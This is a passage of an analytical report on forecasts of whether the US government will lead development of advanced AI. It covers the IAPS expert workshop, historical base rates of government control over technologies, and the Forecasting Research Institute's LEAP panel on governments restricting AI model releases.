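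Participants gave more reasons to doubt that there would be a government project than to expect one. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because it favours free markets or lacks the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. One doubted that AIR-10 would attract much attention from officials, who might care more about later capabilities. One doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the leading companies.

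Three of these five objections are reasons to expect the government to get involved late. Someone could accept all three and still expect it to take control eventually. They might give a 15% chance that the government leads the first AIR-10 project and a 70% chance that it controls the most powerful system two years later. So the 66% left over in the workshop isn't a forecast that companies will control AGI.

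The timing argument also means that the 34% combines different forecasts for different arrival dates. For example, a hypothetical participant might think AIR-10 is equally likely to arrive before or after the end of 2029, and give a 20% chance of government leadership if it arrives early and 48% if it arrives late. Their overall forecast would be 34%. If they became certain that AIR-10 would arrive early, their forecast would fall to 20% without any change in their opinion of the government.

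### Why a consortium came first

Four participants thought the government would not want to choose one winner among several strong companies, and would rather use talent from all of them. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, whereas most other forms would require Congress to approve enormous spending. Two said that consortia had been among the most common forms in the past. However, two participants doubted that the current administration would want to coordinate a large public-private effort, and two expected rivalries between companies to get in the way. One thought a consortium would be especially hard to set up if AIR-10 came soon.

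Two participants also said that a consortium was more likely simply because IAPS had defined it so broadly. Any project with two or more laboratories counts as a consortium, whether the government owns them, hires them or has nationalized one of them. Each of the other four forms involves a single laboratory, so some of the consortium's lead comes from how IAPS divided the possibilities.

A contract with one company avoids having to coordinate rivals. Two participants thought companies might welcome this, since they are already trying to build AIR-10 and would gain funding and perhaps legal protection. A company worried about safety might also want more say over the pace of development, and any company might prefer a contract now to coercion later. But two participants again objected that the government would not want to favor one company over its rivals. One worried that Congress would be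 slow to fund the contract, and one thought private contractors would have weaker cybersecurity than a government laboratory.

The objections to a government laboratory were mostly practical. Four participants said that government laboratories are far behind the leading companies in computing power and especially in talent. One suggested that the government could get around this by banning private AGI research and then hiring the researchers who lost their jobs. Three participants said the political climate doesn't support nationalization, and three said the same about legal compulsion. Two thought the government would be more likely to nationalize a company after seeing an impressive finished system than during training, when officials might not realise what was coming. Two saw no need for compulsion, because companies are already trying to build AIR-10. Participants also warned that employees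 might resign after a nationalization, or leave for another company, possibly a foreign one, after compulsion. One participant argued that a sudden disaster could change all this, though another comment was that the government probably follows the companies' progress closely enough to avoid that kind of surprise.

Congress may refuse to fund a frontier AI project in normal times, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that the government could outspend the whole industry after a major security shock.

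Three participants cited the Department of Defense's large budget and bipartisan support as reasons to expect military control, and four said that national security would be the main reason for having a project. Each reason for civilian control came from a single participant. These reasons included how it would look to put a national AI project under the military, the Department of Energy's better computing facilities, and the risk of excluding the many foreign researchers at leading laboratories.

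### Why the forecasts hardly moved

Participants' final forecasts were close to their initial ones. On the main question, the initial forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9).

R² alone doesn't show that participants left their forecasts unchanged. If all eleven had raised their forecasts by 20 points, R² would have been 1, because the gaps between them would not have changed. Eight of the eleven said they had raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but the changes were fairly small on average. The discussion may have reversed some of these changes, since the final forecasts correlated less with those made after seeing the data (0.86) than with the initial ones (about 0.95, the square root of 0.9). But in a group of eleven, one or two people could produce that difference.

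Participants didn't become more certain either. The average width of their intervals on the main question went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The two people with the lowest final estimates became much less certain. One widened their interval from 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

The participants may have learned nothing new at the workshop, since specialists in US AI policy presumably already knew that Congress can be slow and that China might provoke a government project. But if everyone had the same information, they must have weighed it differently, because the experts' final estimate was still 12 points above the forecasters'. Sarma and colleagues think this kind of disagreement is normal for AGI and expect it to last until AGI arrives or demonstrably fails to.

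Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, would look much the same. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known within months. The 58 people who completed both rounds changed a median of only three of their 13 best estimates, and the researchers concluded that they seemed strongly anchored to their first answers. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate, so those who changed none may have missed a chance to improve. However, the study had no control group, and a second look at the questions might have helped even without feedback or discussion.

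Some of the largest improvements in the reef study came from people who had misunderstood a question or made a mistake. One participant corrected an entry of 60 starfish to 0.6. Similarly, several people at the IAPS workshop first answered the question about military control without noticing that it assumed a government-led project, and they corrected their answers later. There may have been fewer mistakes to fix on the main question.

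*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that the IDEA protocol includes techniques to counter anchoring, such as asking for lower and upper bounds as well as a best estimate. These can help people form an estimate, but they do less to stop people from defending one they have already entered.

The discussion may also have been too short. IAPS had three hours for seven questions, or about 26 minutes each before subtracting the training. For face-to-face sessions, the guide by Hemming and colleagues recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions a day, which is roughly half an hour each. Participants also had much less time to investigate than under the guide's two-to-six-week schedule, although that schedule covers up to 20 or 30 questions and may include long waits for emailed replies. They could not spend two weeks reading about defence procurement or calling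 former colleagues before answering.

More time might not have changed much, though. The reef participants had two weeks to prepare their first answers and ten days for discussion, and they were still reluctant to update. In the existential-risk tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI after months of deliberation. So the short session is a weaker explanation than the other two, but we can't tell from the workshop whether participants kept their forecasts for good reasons or out of habit. Organizers could show a second panel the historical data before asking for any forecasts. If its estimates were much higher, the first panel's starting points probably mattered, although the second panel might have anchored on the data instead.

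### Two contrary readings

IAPS doesn't appear to have repeated the exercise, and the workshop has attracted little public criticism. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wrote that the exercise had confirmed that a new Manhattan Project "was not feasible". The estimates don't support this. An outcome with a 34% chance is feasible, and participants considered a consortium the most likely form, the one that Anderson-Samways and Delaney compare to the Manhattan Project.

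Laye recommends a partnership like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, in which the government would set goals, fund some research, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. Under the IAPS definition, this would be government-led only if the government also controlled when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model; otherwise it would fall in the 66%.

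*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls nationalization or a fully state-run project "very unlikely" because of cost, legal obstacles, ideology and the government's lack of capacity and recent practice. This is compatible with the workshop's 34%, because the closest forms, a government laboratory and nationalization, together received only 8%. The other 26 percentage points went to forms in which private companies could still do the work. The paper also argues that the government would want willing partners, which fits the workshop's preference for consortia and contracts over compulsion.

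### The limits of eleven people and three hours

The workshop had only eleven participants, so one person changing their answer by 22 points would move the average by 2. The gap between experts and forecasters is even less certain. If the answers within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure, the standard error of the difference between groups of six and five would be about 12 points, the same size as the gap. The workshop is therefore weak evidence that policy experts in general expect more government control than forecasters do.

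The method also has little track record over long periods. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies suggesting that Delphi panels can be accurate over decades. Their evidence on superforecasters' long-range accuracy comes from one study of slowly changing conditions, which they don't consider a close match for a possible government takeover of AI development. They suggest the real uncertainty could be wider than 11% to 61%.

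They advise preparing for both outcomes. Protecting AI models from theft is useful whoever builds AIR-10. Other work depends more on the outcome. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, proposes seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control.

Some of the participants' reasons could also go out of date quickly. IAPS published the estimates in 2025, so they don't reflect events in 2026. The doubts about nationalization and compulsion were based on the political climate of the time, and some of the doubts about a consortium were based on the attitude of the current administration. Participants said that the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, both before the 2035 deadline, made the forecast harder.

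## How often governments have controlled important technologies

During the IAPS workshop, the organisers showed participants how often the US government had led the development of earlier technologies. Taken at face value, the figures implied a 59% chance of a government-led project, far above participants' final estimate of 34%. In an earlier count, which drew on a list by Bill Anderson-Samways, who also co-wrote the IAPS report, the US government had controlled only 28% of important innovations. The two counts differ mainly because the researchers included different cases and asked different questions about them.

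### Choosing the cases

The hard part of building a base rate is deciding which past cases to include and how to score them. Here, a case scores 1 if the government controlled the technology, 0 if it didn't, and perhaps a fraction if several parties shared control.

Courts face the same difficulty when they use statistics about a group to judge an individual. The legal scholar Edward Cheng, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), warns that such inferences depend on how people classify the cases. If no principle favours one category over another, anyone can manipulate the result. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two categories lead to opposite predictions about whether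 he was a pacifist.

Franklin's answer is that the best reference class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the new one, provided there are enough of them. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, as the number of bathrooms is with the price of a house. For AGI, the class could be AI technologies that were ambitious, hugely expensive, useful across the economy and open to harmful use. There may be no such cases. IAPS counts a project as a megaproject if it cost more than 0.1% of US GDP, now roughly $30 billion. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost far less, at $780 million.

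If the ideal class is empty, the forecaster has to use wider classes that share only some of the features, and these may give conflicting figures. Franklin says nobody has solved the problem of combining them. He considers any combined figure unreliable when the classes conflict, and the forecaster may then have to argue on other grounds that one class is the closer match. The five classes that IAPS used conflict badly, with government-led shares ranging from 23% to 78%.

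### The earlier count of 28%

Anderson-Samways compiled his original list in 2023 but didn't publish it. Another researcher adjusted it slightly and used it to estimate whether the US government would control the first AGI. The list covers 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023, in three categories: general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy; ambitious technologies that a scientific or engineering field set out to build; and dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and harmful uses.

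The researcher defined control as the ability, just before the technology first succeeded, to make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. This includes joint projects with companies or other countries if the US government holds at least half of the decision-making power, but excludes ordinary regulation. Some innovations received partial scores. The computer, for example, scored 0.33 because several teams developed it under different arrangements.

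| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing the equivalent of $1 billion or more | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

To account for economic growth, a project counts as costly if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal at least a billion dollars of today's GDP.

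Both differences are in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny. If the innovations were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 17 percentage points for war and peace and about 20 for cost, both larger than the differences themselves. One more government-controlled case among the eight costly projects would raise their share from 38% to 50%. The split between war and peace also roughly separates the years from 1914 to about 1990 from the years before and after, so anything else distinctive about those decades could explain the difference.

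The researcher used the splits to adjust the 28% for circumstances in which AGI might arrive. One scenario has a US–China cold war for the next ten years, after which 70% of years are peaceful. Metaculus forecasts at the time gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving within those ten years, so the calculation is:

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%) ≈ 30%

If ten years of peace are followed by a period in which 80% of years are peaceful, the result is about 20%. A separate adjustment, which counts each costly project three times because frontier AI is expensive, gives 31%.

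Multiplying the two adjustments to get a higher estimate would count some of the evidence twice, because some costly projects, including the Manhattan Project, were also wartime projects. The researcher described all these figures as exploratory guesses.

### The five classes in the IAPS data

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney compiled a list of 35 American innovations. They kept the three categories from the earlier list and added megaprojects and past AI developments. They also gave reasons to expect more or less government leadership in each category.

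| Class | Why it might resemble AIR-10 | Expected effect on government leadership | Government-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | AIR-10 would affect many industries | Lower, because companies can profit | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | AIR-10 is hard to build | Higher, because the pay-off is uncertain | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Advanced AI can help or harm | Could go either way | 57% |
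| Megaprojects | AIR-10 may need vast spending | Higher, because governments have more money | 78% |
| Past AI developments | AIR-10 would continue the same field | Lower, if private development continues | 23% |

The way IAPS selected the cases may have widened the gap between the two most extreme figures, those for megaprojects and AI developments. The megaprojects come from an archive of infrastructure costs, and governments pay for a lot of infrastructure. The AI developments had to be historically significant models with more than 1,000 citations, which would exclude classified government systems.

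Workshop participants also received an interactive tool that let them give each class a weight. With equal weights, it produced the 59%, with a wide 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The average of the five shares would be 52%. The tool's figure differs because it uses a linear regression to estimate how belonging to each class changes the chance of government leadership, then predicts the result for AIR-10 from its features. It therefore extrapolates to a combination of features that may have no precedent.

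Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project. In the earlier count, government employees completed about 6 of the 7.7 controlled innovations and contractors completed only 22%. The findings differ partly because the earlier researcher counted the people who built the atomic bomb as government employees, whereas the IAPS report gives the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium. Neither breakdown alone therefore reliably shows whether a government AGI project would use private laboratories. One workshop participant noticed that the IAPS data contained no nationalizations, which somewhat supports the low estimate for nationalization.

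The same data suggest much more military control than participants expected. A simple average across the classes gives a 77% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, compared with the participants' estimate of 46%. IAPS analysed the data this way only after the workshop, so the participants never saw the 77% figure.

### Why one count is twice the other

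The automobile's inventors were German, so the US government had no chance to control it, and it scores 0 in the earlier count. IAPS left it out because its question assumes that AIR-10 is developed in the United States. IAPS dropped many other developments for the same reason, including antibiotics, chlorine gas, the structure of DNA and nanotechnology.

Removing foreign cases shrinks the denominator without changing the number of government-controlled innovations much. If ten of the 27.5 innovations in the earlier count were foreign, which is a guess but a reasonable one given the length of the IAPS list, the share among American innovations would be:

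7.7 ÷ (27.5 − 10) = 44%

That would close about half of the gap between 28% and 59%. Closing the whole gap would require more than 14 of the 27.5 to be foreign.

The 28% concerns US government control of an innovation from anywhere in the world, while the 59% concerns government leadership of an innovation developed in the United States. For the first AGI anywhere, it seems better to start with American cases and multiply by a current estimate of the chance that the United States gets there first. The 28% instead relies on the American share of innovation since 1886, when the US economy was about 2% of its 2020 size. If the chance were 80%, a number chosen for illustration, the 59% would become 47% and the participants' 34% would become 27%. That 27% is almost the same as the 28% base rate, though AIR-10 and AGI are different thresholds.

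The two definitions of control also classify some cases differently. Under the IAPS definition, a government can control a project if it has power over when training starts and stops and a right to a copy of the model. The earlier researcher might not count such a project, because the company could still make most of the important decisions. If the government and a company shared every decision equally, and neither could start or stop the work without the other, the project would probably count under the earlier definition but probably not under the IAPS definition. So neither definition is stricter in every case, and the published shares don't show whether changing the definition raised or lowered the result.

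The two new classes, megaprojects and past AI, account for less than half of the increase in the government-led share. The three classes that IAPS carried over have shares of 40%, 63% and 57%, which already average 53%. The counts also share a compiler and these three classes, so they aren't independent, and averaging them to get about 44% would have little justification.

### The airplane and the human genome

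A critic of the earlier count objected to its score of 0 for the airplane because Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the US government during the Second World War. The researcher replied that the relevant inventors were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they first flew. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about which stage in the airplane's history corresponds to the arrival of AGI.

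The critic applied the Wright brothers' standard to AI. Researchers invented neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, decades ago with very little government involvement. If control is judged at the original invention, AI already counts as privately controlled, whoever builds AGI. The researcher answered that nobody knows whether the crucial step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods, so it is reasonable to use past cases from different stages of development.

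Scoring every technology at several stages would be more informative, and the researcher suggested doing this and weighting the stages by how important each might be for AGI. For the IAPS question, though, the relevant stage is reasonably clear, because IAPS counts a project from the start of the training run until the system reaches the AIR-10 threshold. The closest equivalent for the airplane is the work that first produced a machine capable of flight, so the score of 0 seems right.

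The human genome also scored 0 in the earlier count, which is harder to defend because, as the critic noted, the US government initiated, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. Changing the score to 1 would raise the overall base rate from 28% to 32%. IAPS excluded the project because it wasn't solely American, and excluding it from the earlier count would give a base rate of 29%.

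This one disputed score could change the shares for smaller groups of innovations by much more than a few points, and those groups matter most for adjusting the base rate to AGI. If the earlier list dates the genome to 2003, when the project was completed, changing its score to 1 would raise the peacetime share from 19% to 28% and cut the gap between war and peace by more than half. The project ran for 13 years at about $400 million a year in today's money, so it probably also belongs among the eight costly innovations, whose share would then rise from 38% to 50%.

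### Why the participants stayed well below 59%

The historical data temporarily raised the workshop's estimates. Of the participants who said which classes had influenced them, three mentioned megaprojects, two dual-use technologies and one ambitious science and engineering. Among the five forms of government-led project, participants changed their estimate for the consortium most often, and five people raised it at this stage. Even so, the group's final average was 25 points below the tool's equal-weight result.

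One way to end up at 34% is to treat past AI as by far the closest match. The other four classes average about 60%. Someone who gave past AI 70% of the weight and the other four classes the remaining 30% between them would arrive at:

0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 60% ≈ 34%

This calculation shows that 34% is compatible with the historical data if one thinks the history of AI is a better guide than the history of dams, bombs and rockets. The tool combined the classes differently, and there is no evidence that any participant did this calculation.

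A participant could also have started from 59% and then considered what is different about AI today. Moving from 59% to 34% lowers the odds of a government-led project from about 1.44:1 to about 0.52:1. To justify that change, the new evidence would have to be 2.8 times as likely if a company is going to build AIR-10 as if the government is going to lead the project.

The participants had some evidence of this kind, noting that government laboratories were far behind the companies and weren't trying to catch up. How much this should matter depends on how early a government project would become visible. Suppose the chance of seeing no such project by 2025 was 95% if a company eventually builds AIR-10, but only 35% if the government eventually leads. The forecast that the government leads would then fall from 59% to about 35%. If a government project would probably start late, and the second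 chance was therefore 70%, the forecast would fall only to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but there is real disagreement about how early a project would become visible, since a 2035 deadline leaves plenty of time for one that nobody could see in 2025.

The tool's 59% already reflects the low government share in past AI, so a forecaster who starts from it and then makes a large deduction because private companies have always led the field is partly counting the same evidence twice. It is safer to leave past AI out of the starting point, or to deduct only for what has changed since those earlier models.

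### Whether private money breaks the pattern

A separate RAND report compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none of them is a perfect analogue. The most obvious difference from the atomic bomb is that private companies already finance frontier AI. The developers of GPT-4, for example, didn't need money from Congress to buy their hardware.

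This especially weakens the argument from megaprojects. Governments may have tended to lead expensive projects because private investors wouldn't pay for them, either because the sums were too large or because the returns were too uncertain. If so, what mattered was the lack of private finance, and high cost was only a rough sign of it. AI would then resemble the megaprojects in cost, but the reason governments led them wouldn't apply. The 78% would become relevant again only if AGI came to cost more than companies could raise, or if investors lost confidence before the technology worked.

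A general decline in government leadership is harder to show. The researcher behind the earlier count ordered the innovations by date and found no clear downward trend, although 27.5 cases over more than a century could easily be too few to reveal one. The same researcher estimated that the US share of research and development funding among seven large economies fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. That fall is relevant to whether an important technology will be American, but much less relevant to who would lead an American project.

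*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats the politics of a strategic general-purpose technology as a life cycle, in which the state, firms and researchers cooperate and clash as the technology develops. It draws on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and predicts growing pressure on AI companies to serve national defence. On this view, early private leadership is weak evidence about who will be in charge later, which is a reason not to dismiss the older cases.

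The airplane is a good example of a government taking control of a technology well after its invention. Two private inventors built the first one, and within four decades the major American manufacturers were working for the US government during World War II. Both existing counts record who was in charge when each technology first succeeded. To calculate a base rate for later takeovers, researchers would need to record whether, and how long after its invention, a government gained control of each technology.

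## The LEAP panel on government restrictions of AI releases

A government can intervene in AI without taking over a laboratory, for example by forbidding a company to release a model it has trained. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict a release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that one of them would do so by 2030.

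### The panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it roughly every month through 2028. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters, chosen for accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were especially engaged, so the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

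A LEAP survey takes about 44 minutes, compared with the 10 to 12 that CFR planned for its questionnaire. Some panellists skip a wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 of the 339 experts. The policy experts include staff from RAND, GovAI and IAPS, so LEAP draws partly on the same small community as the other forecasts of AGI governance. Agreement between LEAP and the IAPS workshop would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups.

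Different kinds of experts mostly give similar answers. In the first three waves, the institute compared the groups in pairs on questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. This is some evidence that the mix of professions doesn't drive the results, though economists and policy staff might disagree about governance even if they agree about progress.

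Each wave has a theme, such as security and geopolitics or the automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the second of these. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute compares the reasons given by people with high and low forecasts. These explanations can affect how a forecast should be interpreted. In Wave 5, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the institute's benchmark of human forecasting skill by 2028, two years before the median expert's date, and the institute's short summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that, according to the full report, forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would signify, and some thought the benchmark's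 design favoured AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but it quotes in full the passage missing from the summary.

LEAP's main advantage over CFR's survey and the IAPS workshop is that it can question the same people again. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this may help to separate real changes of view from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from Wave 8, when panellists again forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Surveying different people each time could have shown the small rise in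 the average, but not how many individuals had changed their minds.

### When a government might block a release

The question about releases was part of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

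These figures imply how likely a restriction is in each later period if none has happened by then:

(50% − 25%) ÷ (100% − 25%) = 1/3 between 2028 and 2030

(75% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 1/2 between 2030 and 2034

| Period | Chance that the first restriction comes in this period | Chance if there has been none before |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 25% | 33% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 25% | 50% |
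| After 2034, or never | 25% | |

The last period with a figure is twice as long as the one before it, so the chance per year falls slightly, from about 18% to about 16%. This is a little surprising, because the yearly chance should rise if more capable AI makes governments more likely to step in.

One explanation is that forecasters don't know how willing governments are to block releases. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to be willing, with a 30% chance of blocking a release each year, or reluctant, with a 5% chance. The chance in the first year is 17.5%. After four years without a restriction, the forecaster has good reason to think governments are reluctant, and the chance for the fifth year falls to about 11%. Growing capabilities could raise the yearly chance while this learning lowers it, leaving it roughly level.

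The calculation also treats the median expert as a single person, and there may be no such person. In this invented panel of three, the medians match the published dates but nobody holds that set of views:

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Forecaster B | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Forecaster C | 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Median | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |

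Forecaster B also sees a one-in-three chance of a restriction after 2028, but spread over four years rather than two. The implied rates usefully summarise the panel's answers, but they may not describe how any panellist expects events to unfold.

The 50% is the chance that at least one of three governments will restrict a release by 2030, not the chance that the United States will. If the three acted independently and were equally likely to restrict a release, each would need only about a 21% chance of doing so. If they always acted together, each would have a 50% chance. A British restriction would be enough to resolve the question as yes, even if the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, never blocked anything.

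The figure also can't be compared with the IAPS workshop's 34% for a government-led project, because a government can block a release without controlling the training or acquiring the model. The company could still train larger models and use them internally, so it could build AGI and put it to work without ever offering it to the public. LEAP's question is about how strict the rules are at release, and a single blocked product would count as much as a licensing system for all frontier models.

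### Why some forecasters expect it early and others late

Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. They took this as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, whose powers take effect in August 2026.

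Forecasters who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. They also argued that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

The two groups therefore draw opposite lessons from restraint like Anthropic's, and both could be right. A model can be dangerous enough to justify a ban while its developer's caution makes the ban unnecessary. The disagreement then depends on whether every developer of such a model will be as cautious. If five companies each had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, and decided independently, there would be only a 59% chance that all five held back. The early forecasters' case gets stronger as more companies reach the frontier, and CFR's respondents were almost evenly split on whether that will happen.

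Governments also have options short of a ban. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Officials could examine a model, but because the framework is voluntary, it wouldn't by itself let them stop the release. If officials found a problem and the company agreed to wait, the delay might look like voluntary restraint even though the government had asked for it.

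A disaster could also prompt a ban, but the panel's other answers suggest that governments may act without one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it happens by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 31% chance of such a disaster by 2035, which is approximate because both figures are medians. The panel put the chance of a restriction by 2034 at 75%. Even if every such disaster led to a restriction, at least 44 of those 75 percentage points would have to come from futures without a disaster on that scale. A smaller incident or an alarming test result could still prompt a government to act.

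The panel also considered much larger catastrophes. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would reach that scale, because they expected earlier warning events to lead governments to impose protective mandates.

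*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that officials shouldn't rely on estimates of existential risk because no validated model or method produces them. One of the essay's two writers advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable, so this isn't an objection to forecasting in general. The release forecast also lacks a validated model, but outsiders could observe a blocked release within a few years, and LEAP can then check whether the forecasters who predicted an earlier or a later date were closer.

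### The directive of 12 June 2026

Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count it, because Anthropic had already released both models and the question required a restriction on the release itself.

The directive fits the late forecasters' view that governments tend to act on use rather than publication. But it weakens their other argument, that voluntary restraint makes state action unnecessary, because the company went ahead with the release and the government intervened.

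The directive might not have counted even if it had been issued before the release. It applied to foreign nationals, and a release open to every American may not qualify as a restricted "public release". An export control could also be based on national security rather than safety, and officials may not separate the two as clearly as a forecasting question does. The institute gave only the timing as its reason, so forecasters still have to guess how it would treat a similar directive issued a week before a launch.

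None of the Wave 9 forecasts take the directive into account, so the 50% may already be out of date. If such a directive were twice as likely in a world where one of the three governments blocks a release by 2030 as in a world where none does, the 50% would rise to 67%. That ratio is only an illustration, and there is a good case for a lower one, because a government that can cut off access after a release has less need to prevent the release.

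When the institute published the results, it was still monitoring news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models to see whether any government action would meet its criteria. If it asked the same panellists again and they gave earlier dates, the change would show how seriously they took the directive and other events in between.

### Democracy and international agreement

If governments come to control AGI, it matters a lot whether they are authoritarian. In Wave 9, panelists forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian. Only China and Russia are in that class now. Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two through 2040.

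The panel then considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. This standard is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, so these answers are the closest Wave 9 comes to forecasting politics after AGI. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that the number of authoritarian states would reach four or more by 2040, meaning that at least two of the eight democracies on the list (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) had become authoritarian. The chance of five or more was 5%. Forecasters with higher forecasts argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and that it widens the range of political outcomes, mostly in the less democratic direction.

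The forecast without an assumption about AI is a central estimate of a number of countries, while the 25% is the chance of an unusually bad result, so comparing them doesn't show how much rapid progress adds to the risk. An expert could expect the number to stay at two and still give a 15% chance of four or more, in which case rapid progress would add only 10 points rather than 25.

Even the right comparison might not isolate the effect of AI. Panellists might think, for instance, that rapid progress is most likely during an arms race with China, and the race itself could lead democracies to expand surveillance and emergency powers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also points out this limit of conditional forecasts.

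The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 report no forecasts of treaties, nationalization or US-China relations. The Wave 10 summary, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers the possible benefits of AI. Early in 2026, a separate forecasting team, Sentinel, gave a 6.6% chance (range 4% to 10%) that by 2029 an AI institution resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, with both the United States and China as members, will exist or countries will have agreed by treaty to create one. These conditions are much harder to meet than those in CFR's treaty question, which had a 2035 deadline and didn't require any particular country to join.

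### Predicting what other panellists will say

A reader would also need the probability of rapid progress to turn the 25% into an overall forecast. An early LEAP result doesn't provide that probability, although it appears to.

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted 28% for the slow scenario, 49% for the moderate one and 23% for the rapid one. The institute's report originally presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

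A reader raised two objections. First, panellists would choose the closest of three descriptions, so they could vote for the rapid scenario even if the world fell well short of it. Second, a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A party that expects 45% of the vote might have a 90% or a 10% chance of coming first, depending on its rivals.

Forecasters with very different expectations could both answer 23%. Suppose one is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that every panellist chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. If both report the average share they expect, they give the same answer, but the first sees no chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance.

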